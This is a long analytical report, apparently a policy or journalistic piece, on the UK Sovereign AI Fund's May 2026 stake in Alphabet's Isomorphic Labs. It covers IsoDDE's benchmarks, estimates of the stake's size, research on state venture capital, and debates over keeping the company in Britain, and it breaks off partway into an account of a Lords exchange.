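The latest annual ownership statement in Endole's profile dates from February 2025, a month before the first outside investors came in. If those investors, and later the British government, bought shares in the American parent, the London company would still have only one shareholder, and its filings would not list them.

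Companies House's *ISOMORPHIC LABS LIMITED* lists two directors, both in office since the company's incorporation on 24 February 2021. One is an Irish business executive with an address in Dublin, the other an American lawyer whose address is Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Hassabis is not a director. Large groups often fill a subsidiary's board with their own staff, and a board higher up may make the real decisions. Still, nothing in the filings suggests that anyone outside Alphabet controlled the company.

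According to its accounts, Isomorphic Labs was a research business that was growing quickly but sold very little. It had 43 staff in 2022, 71 in 2023 and 125 in 2024, though these figures may not include everyone in the foreign offices. Research and development spending quadrupled to £49 million in 2023, and the loss after tax rose from £17 million to £60 million. Sifted found no turnover for that year, only about $583,000 of other income from partnerships.

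Endole does not show Isomorphic's loss for 2024, but it was probably roughly £70 million. The parent put in £182 million that year, yet net assets (what the company owns minus what it owes) rose by only about £110 million, to £123 million. Endole has no turnover figure for 2024 either, although drug companies made their first large payments to Isomorphic around then. Isomorphic may have spread that income over several years or recorded it under another heading.

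These were still the latest public accounts when the British government invested in May 2026. The accounts for 2025 were not due until the end of September.

### From the shape of a protein to a medicine

Most medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body and changing what it does. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, often with small pockets in its surface. A molecule that fits the right pocket can, for example, block a protein that a tumour needs to grow. If chemists know the shape of the pocket, they can design molecules for it; otherwise they have to test large numbers of compounds to see which ones attach.

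Laboratories can determine a protein's shape by experiment, but this can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment would. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Drug designers need to know more than the shape of the protein alone, however, because many proteins change shape when a drug binds to them, and some pockets open only then.

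AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, predicts the structure of a protein and a drug molecule together, which researchers call co-folding. It also covers DNA, RNA and groups of several proteins, according to Isomorphic Labs' *Rational drug design with AlphaFold 3*. A chemist can draw a new molecule on a computer and see how it would probably fit in the protein's pocket before anyone makes it. The model was much weaker on proteins and molecules unlike those in its training data, which is a serious limitation for inventing new drugs.

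A predicted structure also does not show how tightly the molecule binds, known as its binding affinity. Two molecules can sit in nearly the same position in the same pocket while one binds a thousand times more strongly. The weaker one may need a dose so large that it causes side effects. The established way to estimate affinity on a computer is free-energy perturbation (FEP), which simulates the movements of atoms to calculate how changing a molecule would alter its affinity. FEP is slow, takes a lot of computing power, and normally starts from a structure already measured in a laboratory.

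IsoDDE, the company's drug design engine, is a set of models intended to fill these gaps. Isomorphic Labs (2026) described some of IsoDDE's abilities on 10 February. It predicts structures, as AlphaFold 3 does, and estimates binding affinity without needing a measured structure. It can also search a protein for pockets before any molecule is known to bind there. The company reported large improvements for antibodies, which are proteins that recognise a specific target. Many newer medicines are based on them.

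### How IsoDDE performed

The company published its results in a technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026). The figures below come from a trade-press summary of the report, *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*.

| Task | Test set | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a small molecule in a protein | Runs N' Poses, least familiar cases | 50% correct | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
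| Placing a small molecule in a protein | FoldBench | 75.99% correct | AlphaFold 3: 64.90% |
| Fitting an antibody to its target | FoldBench | 75.58% correct | AlphaFold 3: 47.90% |
| Fitting an antibody very accurately | 334 new complexes | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17% |
| Estimating binding affinity | FEP+ 4 | correlation 0.85 | FEP+, a physics-based program: 0.78 |
| Estimating binding affinity | OpenFE | correlation 0.73 | FEP+: 0.72 |
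| Estimating binding affinity | CASP16 | correlation 0.75 | Next best method: 0.65 |
| Finding pockets | Proteins held back from training | score 0.75 | P2Rank, an open program: 0.51 |

The company gave most prominence to the result in the first row. Runs N' Poses contains 2,600 high-resolution structures of proteins with small molecules attached, according to *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026). The hardest group, cases with no more than 20 per cent similarity to the training data, is small. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) compared four other models on it using 90 molecules. On a set of that size, 50 per cent against 23.3 per cent would mean about 45 correct predictions against 21.

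That is still a big difference, and it is statistically significant according to the technical report. But the lead over AlphaFold 3 depends heavily on how unfamiliar the cases are. On FoldBench, IsoDDE was ahead by 11 percentage points for small molecules, a good improvement but far from a doubling. The antibody results were stronger on both test sets. IsoDDE's share of very accurate antibody predictions rose from 39 to 59 per cent with 1,000 runs of the model, which took much more computing.

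IsoDDE's advantage over physics-based methods is smaller than the company's publicity suggests. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted affinities rise and fall exactly in line with the measured ones. IsoDDE was clearly better than FEP+ on one test set and about as good on the other. Matching FEP+ would still be valuable to a drug company, because IsoDDE does not need a measured structure and takes far less computing.

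Speed alone was no longer new, because researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already presented an open model in *Boltz-2* that was at least 1,000 times more efficient than FEP. It was less accurate than FEP, with a correlation of 0.62 on OpenFE. *Deep Learning for Protein-Ligand Binding* quotes the computational chemist David Pearlman, who thought a gap that large could deter a working chemist. IsoDDE seems to have closed that gap. Its result on CASP16 is harder to interpret, because the set has only 140 protein-molecule pairs, involving just two proteins. CASP16 began as a blind contest, but IsoDDE was tested after the contest had ended.

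The company's most striking example was cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of other proteins. For about 15 years, researchers knew of one main place where a drug could bind to it. Experiments then revealed a second pocket, which is hidden until a molecule binds. IsoDDE located both from the amino acid sequence. It did much less well on hidden pockets in general, scoring 0.17. The alternative, P2Rank, scored 0.10, and finding hidden pockets remains a largely unsolved task.

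### What outsiders cannot check

DeepMind described earlier versions of AlphaFold in detail and gave other researchers access to them, but Isomorphic has kept IsoDDE to itself. Its 27-page report gives little information about how the models work, as Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’* noted. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who works on open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE a major advance but said "we know nothing of the details".

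Scientists can repeat the tests on the open models, but they cannot run IsoDDE on the same cases or on molecules they choose themselves. They also cannot inspect its training data to check that it doesn't include the test answers. There is no particular reason to think the company cheated, but developers usually choose which tests to publish, and independent testing often finds weaknesses they missed.

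It is also unclear how much IsoDDE owes to private data. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried hard to get drug companies' unpublished structures. Gabriele Corso, who helped to develop Boltz-2, doubted that such data had been essential, because his team was still making progress with public data. Jaderberg said only that the advance came from computing power, data and algorithms. He also said that Isomorphic had other versions of IsoDDE, including some for its partners, so the published scores may not reflect the performance of the tools its chemists use.

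Later evidence gives Corso's view some support. In July 2026, Aureka AI Research's *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* presented OpenDDE, a free model trained on public data. It got 70.0 per cent of FoldBench's antibody cases right, not far below the 75.58 per cent that Isomorphic had reported five months earlier. The two teams may not have run the test in the same way, and OpenDDE did not yet estimate binding affinity. Even so, a lead in predicting structures may not last long. If it doesn't, Isomorphic's value will depend more on its other models and, above all, on whether it can turn predictions into medicines.

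### Partners and the money they pay

Isomorphic signed its first two partnerships at the end of 2023 and announced them in January 2024. In such deals, a drug company usually pays a sum upfront and promises much more if the work reaches agreed milestones, such as the start of a clinical trial or the approval of a drug. Headline figures tend to combine the upfront and milestone payments.

Eli Lilly paid Isomorphic $45 million upfront and could pay another $1.7 billion, according to Sifted. Novartis paid $37.5 million upfront and could pay another $1.2 billion. The two upfront payments total $82.5 million, less than 3 per cent of what the deals could bring in. Most experimental drugs fail, so Isomorphic will probably never receive much of the rest.

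The upfront payments show that two large drug companies, with plenty of chemists to judge the technology, thought it worth paying for. Novartis started with three particularly difficult targets and added up to three more research programmes in February 2025, according to Isomorphic Labs's website. Fiona Marshall, Novartis's head of biomedical research, said the work had explored kinds of molecule that traditional methods could not reach. This is better evidence than a benchmark score in one respect, because Novartis had worked with the technology for a year, but Novartis has an interest in the project's success.

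A third partnership, with Johnson & Johnson, followed on 20 January 2026. The upfront figures above do not include it.

Investors had provided far more money than these partners. Isomorphic announced its first external round, of $600 million, on 31 March 2025, as Citeline's *Isomorphic Adds To Growing AI War Chest With First External Funding Round* reported at the time. Pratty later dated it to May. Thrive Capital led the round, but Alphabet and its venture arm GV also took part, according to BioPharma Dive, so not all the money came from outside the group.

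The round raised £474 million by the government's figure, enough to last more than six years if losses had stayed at £70 million a year. The money would have run out sooner because the company was spending more each year and clinical trials are expensive. But Isomorphic could also draw on its rich parent company and on cash from two of the world's largest drug companies.

### Still no drug in human trials

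A new medicine normally starts with several years of discovery, in which chemists find and improve a promising molecule. Researchers then test its safety in cells and animals, which is called preclinical work. Clinical trials follow, first to check safety in people and later to find out whether the drug works. The trials often take more than five years. Hassabis said in 2024 that he hoped to cut discovery from an average of five years to two.

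By May 2026, five years after it was founded, Isomorphic had begun preclinical work but had not given a drug to a patient. Its own programmes were mainly in cancer and immunology, the areas it had named when announcing the 2025 round. It said then that the money would help move programmes towards the clinic, and Isomorphic Labs (2026) used almost the same words about the Series B fourteen months later. Jaderberg said the engine had identified "viable candidates with unprecedented speed", but the company did not name any in the announcement or give a date for a trial.

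In 2025 Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic would have drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. When the year ended without a clinical trial, he said he had meant preclinical trials, which the company had started. Isomorphic met its target if he meant preclinical trials, but investors and patients would have understood his original statement as a promise of tests in people, and the company missed that target. In November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) still described clinical trials as a future step.

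Five years without a clinical trial is not unusual for a drug company, particularly one that spent much of that time building its tools. But without trials, nobody could yet know whether IsoDDE produces better medicines. A molecule can bind tightly to the right pocket on a protein and still fail because the body breaks it down too quickly, it harms the liver, or blocking the protein does not help patients.

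## The investment of 12 May 2026: what was announced and how large it could be

Isomorphic announced its $2.1 billion Series B on 12 May 2026, when it still had no drug in human trials. Only one biotechnology company, Altos Labs, had ever raised more in a venture round, according to BioCentury's *Isomorphic aims to scale new predictive AI model with $2.1B* (2026). Altos raised $3 billion in 2022.

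Thrive Capital led the round, as it had the first one. Isomorphic Labs named six other investors: Alphabet, GV, CapitalG, MGX, Temasek and the Sovereign AI Fund. GV and CapitalG are Alphabet's investment funds, so three of the seven investors belonged to the group that already controlled the company. Dong Jing (董静), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in October 2026, cited reports that Alphabet had provided a large part of the money. Investors outside the group therefore provided less than the full $2.1 billion, perhaps much less. Hassabis had declined to reveal the valuation or how much of the company Alphabet owned.

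### What the money was for

Isomorphic planned to spend the money on developing and running IsoDDE, moving its drug programmes towards clinical trials, and hiring at its offices in London, Switzerland and the United States. It had 17 active programmes in cancer, immunology and cardiovascular disease (Buntz, 2026, *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*). The company now hoped to start its first clinical trial by the end of 2026.

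In an interview with Garfinkle (2026), *Demis Hassabis on his rush to ‘solve all disease’*, Hassabis said the obvious near-term use for the money was more computing power, which would let the company run more experiments. He added that Isomorphic needs less computing power than a laboratory trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities in every area. He had no doubt that the company would eventually build automated laboratories, but thought the technology needed more research first.

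None of these plans committed Isomorphic to spending the money in Britain. Isomorphic also wrote that the round would support its "existing hiring targets", so it had presumably planned many of the new jobs before the fund invested.

### What the government disclosed

Officials said the purchase was the fund's third equity investment and that Isomorphic was the ninth company it had supported, counting the six that received computing time. They repeated that the fund typically invests £1 million to £10 million, but withheld the actual amount as commercially sensitive. In late July, EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026) still described the amounts of all three investments as undisclosed.

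The UK government gave a reason for withholding the amount, but did not mention the percentage it had bought, the rights attached to the shares, or any conditions that Isomorphic had accepted, such as keeping its headquarters or a certain number of jobs in London. Officials wrote that the companies in the portfolio have a "meaningful presence" in Britain and are expected to create jobs there. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Isomorphic would owe the state anything if it did not create those jobs. On its website, Sovereign AI promised the company supercomputer access, visas and other state support, without giving quantities.

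Isomorphic has a commercial reason to keep some of this secret. Publishing both the amount invested and the percentage stake would reveal its valuation, and a company may not want its next investors to know what the last ones paid. Isomorphic was still keeping its valuation private in November, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

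But the amount alone would not reveal the valuation. A better reason for withholding the amount is that other founders could use it when they negotiate with the fund. This seems fairly weak in Isomorphic's case, since few British start-ups could argue for the same treatment as a company raising $2.1 billion.

### How large the stake could be

Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) gives the fund's £500 million as $675 million, a rate of $1.35 to the pound. At that rate, the usual maximum of £10 million is $13.5 million, or 0.64 per cent of the $2.1 billion round. The whole fund would have been about 32 per cent of the round.

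An upper limit on the stake can be calculated without knowing the valuation. If every investor paid the same price per share, the fund's stake equals its share of the round multiplied by the fraction of the company that the round's investors bought. An investment of £10 million would be 0.64 per cent of the round. If the round's investors bought 10 per cent of Isomorphic, that investment would give the fund 0.064 per cent of the company. If they bought a third, which would be a lot for a single round at this stage, the fund would own 0.21 per cent. So if the fund invested £10 million or less, the purchase gave the state less than 0.64 per cent of Isomorphic whatever the valuation was, and very probably less than 0.25 per cent.

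A more exact figure requires the post-money valuation, which neither the company nor the press reported in May. The valuations published in the press were for a later round. *Alphabet’s biolab in funding talks at $40B valuation* (Gonzalez, 2026) put the valuation under discussion in October at $40 billion, and *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round* (Dina, 2026) put it at about $50 billion by November. Dong described the new target as a steep rise, so the May valuation was probably well below $40 billion.

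The table below is therefore an illustration. The $10 billion and $20 billion valuations are round numbers chosen to show the scale, and the $40 billion column uses the figure from October.

| Amount invested | Share of the round | Stake at $10 billion | Stake at $20 billion | Stake at $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 0.06% | 0.014% | 0.007% | 0.003% |
| £10 million | 0.64% | 0.14% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
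| £20 million | 1.3% | 0.27% | 0.14% | 0.07% |
| £49.8 million | 3.2% | 0.67% | 0.34% | 0.17% |
| £500 million (the whole fund) | 32% | 6.8% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

The third row uses the higher limit in the metadata of the fund's website. The fourth uses the money DSIT had set aside for Sovereign AI's financial assets in 2026–27. The fund could have invested more than its usual £10 million, but not much more without spending most of its year's budget for shares on one company. Even then it would have owned less than 1 per cent of Isomorphic at any valuation above about $7 billion.

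### What rights a small shareholder has

British company law gives shareholders more power as their holdings grow. Holders of more than half the votes can pass ordinary resolutions, including one to remove a director. Holders of more than a quarter can block special resolutions, which companies need for changes such as rewriting their constitution. Shareholders with 5 per cent can force the directors to call a general meeting. A holder with 0.1 per cent has none of these powers by itself, but it can vote, receive the annual accounts, and ask a court for help if those running the company unfairly harm its interests as a shareholder.

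Even these rights may not apply, because the fund may have bought its shares in Isomorphic's American parent. American state law would then govern the fund's rights as a shareholder. Delaware, where many American companies register, lets small shareholders inspect certain company records if they have a proper purpose, but it doesn't give them much influence over decisions either.

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which commonly carry a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Suppose the fund paid £10 million and another company later bought Isomorphic for half the Series B valuation. An ordinary shareholding of the same size would return £5 million, but with a standard preference the fund could recover its £10 million, as long as the sale price covered all the investors with the same protection. Sovereign AI promises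 founders that it will match private investors' terms, so it probably received the same kind of shares as they did.

The Fund is less likely to have received all the same rights. Companies often give only "major investors", those who hold more than a set number of shares, regular financial reports and the right to buy enough shares in later rounds to avoid dilution. Board seats usually go only to the lead investor and perhaps one or two others. In a $2.1 billion round, an investor with £10 million could easily fall below the threshold for a major investor. It would probably also have to sell its shares if the large holders sold theirs.

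A company can offer special terms to an investor it particularly wants, often in a side letter, which is a separate agreement with that investor alone. Isomorphic could have used one to promise the government information about its British staff or early notice of a plan to move its headquarters. Such a promise would have been worth more to the fund than another 0.1 per cent of the shares. The government has not disclosed whether it asked for one.

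### How the deal fits an early-stage fund

The investment in Isomorphic did not break the fund's own rules, despite the mismatch in The Stack's headline between a "pre-seed to growth" fund and a Google-owned laboratory. The quoted phrase includes "growth", and officials wrote in the notes to their announcement that the fund would invest at both the early and growth stages. But a reader of the announcement's main text could easily conclude that Isomorphic was an early-stage company, and Global Government Forum included it among the first early-stage companies to receive the fund's money.

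Isomorphic was at an early stage scientifically. It had never tested a medicine in people, and the risk that its drugs would fail was as real as at a much smaller company. But public funds also support early-stage companies because they find it hard to raise money, and Isomorphic had raised $600 million the year before. Travers Smith linked the government's thinking to the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who has argued that the state should help young companies through the "Valley of Death", the period when they have used up their first money and cannot yet attract private investors. In return, the state would keep shares and, like any venture fund, count on a few big successes. Isomorphic may well become one of those successes, but it never faced that gap in funding.

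The same money would also have bought much larger stakes elsewhere. With £10 million, the fund could have bought a fifth of each of two young companies valued at £25 million apiece.

### Whether the public money made a difference

Additionality is economists' term for the difference between what happened with public money and what would have happened without it. The investment could have changed how much Isomorphic raised or what the company went on to do in Britain.

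The UK fund's investment almost certainly did not change the size of the round by much. Four days before the announcement, Bloomberg's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs to Raise $2 Billion in Funding* (2026) described advanced talks on a round of more than $2 billion, with Thrive set to lead and Alphabet taking part. The British fund may already have been in the talks, but it is very unlikely that the other investors were waiting for it. Hassabis told Bloomberg that he had gone back to a familiar backer because he did not want to spend months "road-showing", according to Quartz (2026). Founders who are short of money usually can't avoid that. Without the fund, another investor could have covered its $13.5 million, or Isomorphic could have raised 0.64 per cent less.

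The deal could still score very well on one of the measures ministers chose for the fund, which is how much private capital it mobilised. If the fund invested £10 million and counted the rest of the round as private capital, it could report mobilising about £155 for every pound it invested, even though some of that money came from two other governments' funds.

The fund's other support does not help Isomorphic much either. The company wanted computing power, but a full award of 1 million GPU hours would be worth only about £2 million at £2 an hour, less than 0.2 per cent of what it had just raised. Its parent, Alphabet, also designs its own AI processors and runs some of the world's largest data centres. Hassabis called a full separation from Alphabet "definitely one of the options", and public computing could matter a little more if that happened. The fast visa decisions may be more useful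 to the company, but the government could offer those to important employers without buying their shares.

The case for the investment therefore rests mainly on the relationship it creates. Isomorphic has big decisions to make, including where to run its first clinical trials and where to build any automated laboratories. The state runs the National Health Service, regulates medicines in Britain, and has a programme that pays for automated laboratories. A team that talks to Isomorphic regularly could hear about its plans early and make a British site easier to choose. This is plausible even with a very small stake. But the company would presumably talk to the health service anyway, and the government has published no evidence that owning shares has given it better access.

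A second argument is that state investment might show scientists and investors that Britain takes AI drug design seriously. It would add little to the reputation of Isomorphic itself, whose founder, Demis Hassabis, has a Nobel Prize and whose partners include Novartis and Eli Lilly. The investment probably did more for the reputation of the fund, which was a month old and wanted to be founders' first choice. It could now say that Hassabis had accepted its money, which might help it win deals with younger companies, where its investments matter more. That would be a real benefit, but investing in an Alphabet company's Series B is an odd way to get it.

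The last argument is that taxpayers could make a profit. James Wise, the fund's chair, said in his Anglofuturism interview that taxpayers bear the losses and keep the gains under the arrangement. He included ordinary Britons getting some of the gains in what he called economic sovereignty, which he distinguished from having suppliers that nobody can switch off. This argument doesn't depend on additionality. If the fund took a place that a private investor would otherwise have filled, the company was no better off, but the public would receive any profit that would have gone to that investor.

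The possible gains are modest, however. If the shares rose fivefold, a £10 million investment would be worth £50 million. The £40 million gain would equal 8 per cent of the fund's original money and cover several failed investments elsewhere. But growth on that scale is harder for a company already worth billions. From $20 billion, Isomorphic would have to reach $100 billion, or more if it issued new shares, whereas a start-up valued at £25 million would only have to reach £125 million.

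Britain would benefit from Isomorphic's success even if it owned no shares. Wise made this argument about DeepMind, citing the income tax its staff paid, the team that stayed in London and the billions that Alphabet spent there. The stake adds a share of the investment gains, though a very small one on any likely figures.

### Research on state venture capital

The best-known international study of government venture capital is *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital*, published in 2015 by James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann. They compared companies that had only private venture investors, only government-backed ones, or both. Companies with both raised more money than those with only private investors, and far more than those with only government-backed investors. They were also more likely to exit successfully, through a stock market listing or a sale to another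 company. Countries and industries with more government venture capital had more venture investment overall, which suggests that public money mostly added to private money instead of replacing it.

The researchers attributed the better exits largely to the extra money that companies with both kinds of investor had received. Isomorphic received at most 0.64 per cent extra if the fund kept to its usual range, so the finding may offer little support for the deal, even though the fund invested alongside private firms. State funds may also join companies that were going to do well anyway. The researchers used statistical methods to reduce this selection problem, but could not assign government investors to companies at random.

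An earlier version of their paper, from 2010, is less encouraging. In that analysis, companies did better than purely privately funded ones when government-backed investors supplied a moderate share of their money, and worse when the share was large. The poor results came mainly from times when private venture capital was plentiful, and the good results came only from funds that governments supported but did not own outright. The state owns the Sovereign AI Fund outright, and the fund invested when private money for AI was abundant. Its share of the Isomorphic round was probably too small for either pattern to be a useful guide to the company's prospects, but the finding about ownership matters for the rest of the portfolio, where the fund's share is larger.

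Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) has a stronger design, although it studies grants instead of share purchases. The US Department of Energy ranked small companies that applied for research grants, and Howell compared those just above the cut-off with those just below, two groups that should otherwise have been similar. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 per cent. The effect was stronger for companies short of money. Later and larger grants had little effect.

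Howell also tested whether the grants signalled quality to investors, and concluded that they probably did not. The grants seem to have helped because companies used the money to build and test prototypes. This is evidence against the argument that a state investor's approval is valuable in itself, at least for small American energy companies. It also suggests that public money makes the most difference when a company would otherwise have to leave some work undone. Isomorphic was far from that position, so the research supports the fund's smaller investments better than this one.

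### MGX and Temasek

Bloomberg emphasised the new support from sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investors that usually manage a country's savings or reserves. Besides the British fund, the round's state-backed investors were Temasek and MGX. Both certainly had far more to invest than the British fund, but Isomorphic did not disclose how much either invested, so it is impossible to know whether their stakes were larger than Britain's.

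Singapore founded Temasek in 1974 to manage state-owned companies, and its finance ministry is still the only shareholder. Its portfolio was worth S$434 billion (about US$324 billion) in March 2025, around 480 times the Sovereign AI Fund's original £500 million. Temasek owns large stakes in Singaporean companies such as Singapore Airlines. It also invests worldwide for long-term returns, some of which help pay for Singapore's public spending, so its investment in Isomorphic can succeed without the company opening an office in Singapore.

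MGX is closer to the British fund in age and focus. Abu Dhabi created it in 2024 to invest in AI and related technology, with the state investor Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. Its aims are partly strategic, because Abu Dhabi wants to be a centre for AI as its economy becomes less dependent on oil. But MGX has made very large investments, including in data centres and in American AI companies such as OpenAI. Press reports at its launch suggested it could eventually manage $100 billion.

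The Sovereign AI Fund has a harder task than Temasek and much less money. It aims to make a profit, but only from companies with ties to Britain, which it also hopes to keep in the country. Temasek can spread its risk across countries and industries. A £10 million loss would be about 0.004 per cent of Temasek's portfolio, but 2 per cent of the Sovereign AI Fund's original money and a fifth of what DSIT had set aside for its financial assets that year.

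## The dispute over ownership, control and accountability, May to December 2026

Temasek can profit from Isomorphic wherever the company operates, but the Sovereign AI Fund also wants it to stay in Britain. Critics argued that the fund had no way to keep any of its companies there. MPs and journalists asked how the fund had chosen its managing partner and whether her own financial interests overlapped with its investments.

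### "Leverage, not control"

In its strategy essay of May 2026, Sovereign AI wrote that British companies had too often raised money abroad, and that Britain could not fix this by outspending larger economies. Instead, the fund would concentrate on a few fields and help young companies establish themselves in Britain. The idea seems to be that a company whose staff, customers and investors are already in Britain will find it hard to leave, and that enough such companies would give Britain its "sovereign edge".

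In a speech on 28 April, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) explained that ministers thought Britain needed bargaining power because five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from around 60 per cent a year earlier. She wanted Britain to be "a keystone in the global tech architecture", working closely with other middle-sized powers, rather than to build everything for itself. Experts who spoke to the political news site PoliticsHome also preferred partial leverage to full sovereignty, which they thought would cost a huge amount, produce less secure and less competitive products, and reduce Britain's say over global standards.

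*UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026), a note for American exporters from the US International Trade Administration, puts the British position more bluntly. It quotes the British government as saying that sovereign AI is "about leverage, not control", and adds that there is no British technology stack without American companies. The agency promotes American exports, so this reading suits it, and it does not name the speaker. The phrase is not in Kendall's April speech, in which she asked for "greater control and greater leverage". She again called for "greater sovereign control" in June, in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*.

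According to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued that sovereignty does not require owning every layer of the technology, only enough leverage for Britain to make its own choices where it matters. But in February he had told entrepreneurs that Britain needed "greater British technology ownership" before it could demand more influence (Narayan, 2026, *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*).

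Isomorphic is controlled by Alphabet, so it is a poor choice if influence has to start with British ownership. The investment makes more sense if leverage is enough, because a government has some power over whatever is on its territory. In March 2021 Italy used new European export rules to stop about 250,000 doses of AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine from going to Australia. It didn't need shares in AstraZeneca because the doses were in Italy.

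An AI model is harder to keep in Britain than a vaccine because its owner can copy it to a computer abroad in minutes. Scientists, laboratories and clinical trials take longer to move, so Britain's leverage over Isomorphic would come mostly from the company's work in London. Britain already had that leverage before the fund bought any shares.

### What a foreign owner can move

Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) had raised the underlying worry in October 2025, six months before the fund launched, when it warned Britain against repeating "the DeepMind pattern". In this pattern, a company does excellent research but has to sell itself to a foreign buyer to reach the market, and Britain keeps some influence but not control. Isomorphic grew out of DeepMind seven years after DeepMind was sold, under the same American owner.

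Tom Darling, in the New Statesman article *Who owns the future?*, gave a recent example of the effects of depending on American companies. Users around the world briefly lost access to Anthropic's most capable models after the US government placed export controls on the company. Darling works for The New Contract, a campaign group that had sent the UK government freedom of information requests about the fund. He reported that the government had attached no conditions to the fund's investments, and argued that it therefore could not stop companies from relocating or selling themselves to a large technology company.

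Isomorphic already belongs to a large technology company, Alphabet, so the main question is what Alphabet could move out of Britain. Research is the hardest to move, because it depends on people who have homes and families in London. Patents are much easier, because one company in a group can transfer them to another by signing a document, while the scientists stay in London. The London company might then work as a contractor, receiving its costs plus a margin, and the new owner of the patents would collect the income from any successful drug.

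Multinational companies often do this. British tax law generally treats such a transfer as a sale at market price, so the Treasury would collect some tax, but a patent on an untested drug may be worth little at the time. Most of the profit would come years later, and other countries would tax it. Isomorphic has not announced any plan of this kind.

The fund's shares would do little to stop Alphabet from moving the patents abroad. If the fund owns part of Isomorphic's American parent, it would keep its share of the patents wherever they went within that parent's group, but Britain would lose tax revenue. If it owns part of the London company and Alphabet moved the patents out for less than they were worth, the fund could go to court as a mistreated minority shareholder. Courts in such cases usually order the majority to buy the minority's shares at a fair price, which would leave the patents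 abroad.

### What could keep Isomorphic in Britain

Isomorphic's strongest tie to Britain is probably talent. DeepMind stayed in London for years after Google bought it, although no British state shareholding required it to. An owner that moved a research company abroad would risk losing many of the people who made it worth buying. The government can strengthen this tie with good universities and quick visas. But Isomorphic could still shift abroad gradually by keeping its headquarters in London and doing most of its hiring at its foreign offices.

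A shareholder agreement could deal with some of this. The fund could ask for a veto over moving the headquarters or transferring patents out of the country, or for the right to sell its shares back at a good price if Isomorphic did either. Even a tiny shareholder can have such rights, because they come from the contract and don't depend on how many votes it holds.

SoftBank's purchase of Arm shows what such promises can achieve. In 2016 SoftBank gave legally binding undertakings to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and to double its British staff within five years. The undertakings expired in 2021, and in March 2022 Arm announced that it would cut up to 15 per cent of its workforce, mostly in Britain and the United States. SoftBank made its promises when it wanted goodwill for a £24 billion takeover under the rules for listed companies. Isomorphic is private, and an investor with perhaps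 £10 million to offer could not have asked for much in a $2.1 billion round.

A government can also attach conditions to grants and other support, as Israel has long done. A company that accepts Israeli state research grants needs permission to transfer the resulting know-how abroad, and may have to repay up to six times what it received. The Sovereign AI Fund also sets enforceable terms for some of its grants. Under the UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* (2026), the lead applicant must be registered in Britain, and a company that wants the state to pay more than half the costs must give others broad access to what it builds.

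This approach would work better for a start-up than for Isomorphic. If a full award of supercomputer time is worth £2 million, an Israeli-style penalty on it would be at most £12 million, less than 1 per cent of what Isomorphic raised in May. Isomorphic may have more need of things it cannot easily buy elsewhere, such as access to patients and health records through the National Health Service. Darling wanted public-interest conditions on companies' use of public data, energy and land. Conditions on data would probably influence a drug company more than conditions on a small purchase of shares.

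A special share, often called a golden share, gives a government a veto over certain decisions however few shares it owns. The British government has special shares in the defence companies BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, which stop any single foreign investor from holding more than 15 per cent. It wrote these rules while it owned the companies, before selling them to the public. To get a special share in Isomorphic, the government would need Alphabet's consent, and a limit on foreign ownership would make no sense while Alphabet is in control. The best time to ask would be during a separation of Isomorphic from the rest of the group, which Hassabis has described as an option.

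Even full state control lasts only as long as ministers want it. In his February speech, Narayan praised Inmos, a chipmaker that a Labour government founded in 1978 with £50 million, and complained that Margaret Thatcher's government had sold it too early. The state owned most of Inmos, and no shareholder agreement or special share could have stopped the government from selling its own shares.

The factory that Inmos built in Newport later became a test of the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The Act lets ministers review deals in which someone gains control of assets such as patents, or of a company, usually by passing 25, 50 or 75 per cent of its shares or votes. They can block a deal, undo it or attach conditions. In November 2022 ministers ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86 per cent of the Newport factory. An American company, Vishay,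 bought it in 2024, so the factory remained foreign-owned.

Ministers can use the Act only to protect national security, so they cannot block a deal just because Britain would lose jobs or profits. The Act also applies only to transactions. Alphabet set Isomorphic up itself, so there was no takeover to review, and the Act does not stop a company from hiring abroad or moving its head office. Ministers might be able to use it if Alphabet sold Isomorphic or its technology to a buyer that worried the security services.

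The Act is the only one of these legal protections known to cover Isomorphic. The UK government announced no others, and Darling's report of investments made without conditions suggests there were none. A private side letter, if one exists, cannot reassure the public until it is published.

### The Lords exchange of 1 June

Members of the House of Lords raised several of these problems on 1 June 2026, less than three weeks after the investment. One peer welcomed the fund but thought the bigger challenge came later, when growing companies turned to foreign investors and platforms. The peer asked what the government would do to keep those companies' headquarters in Britain.

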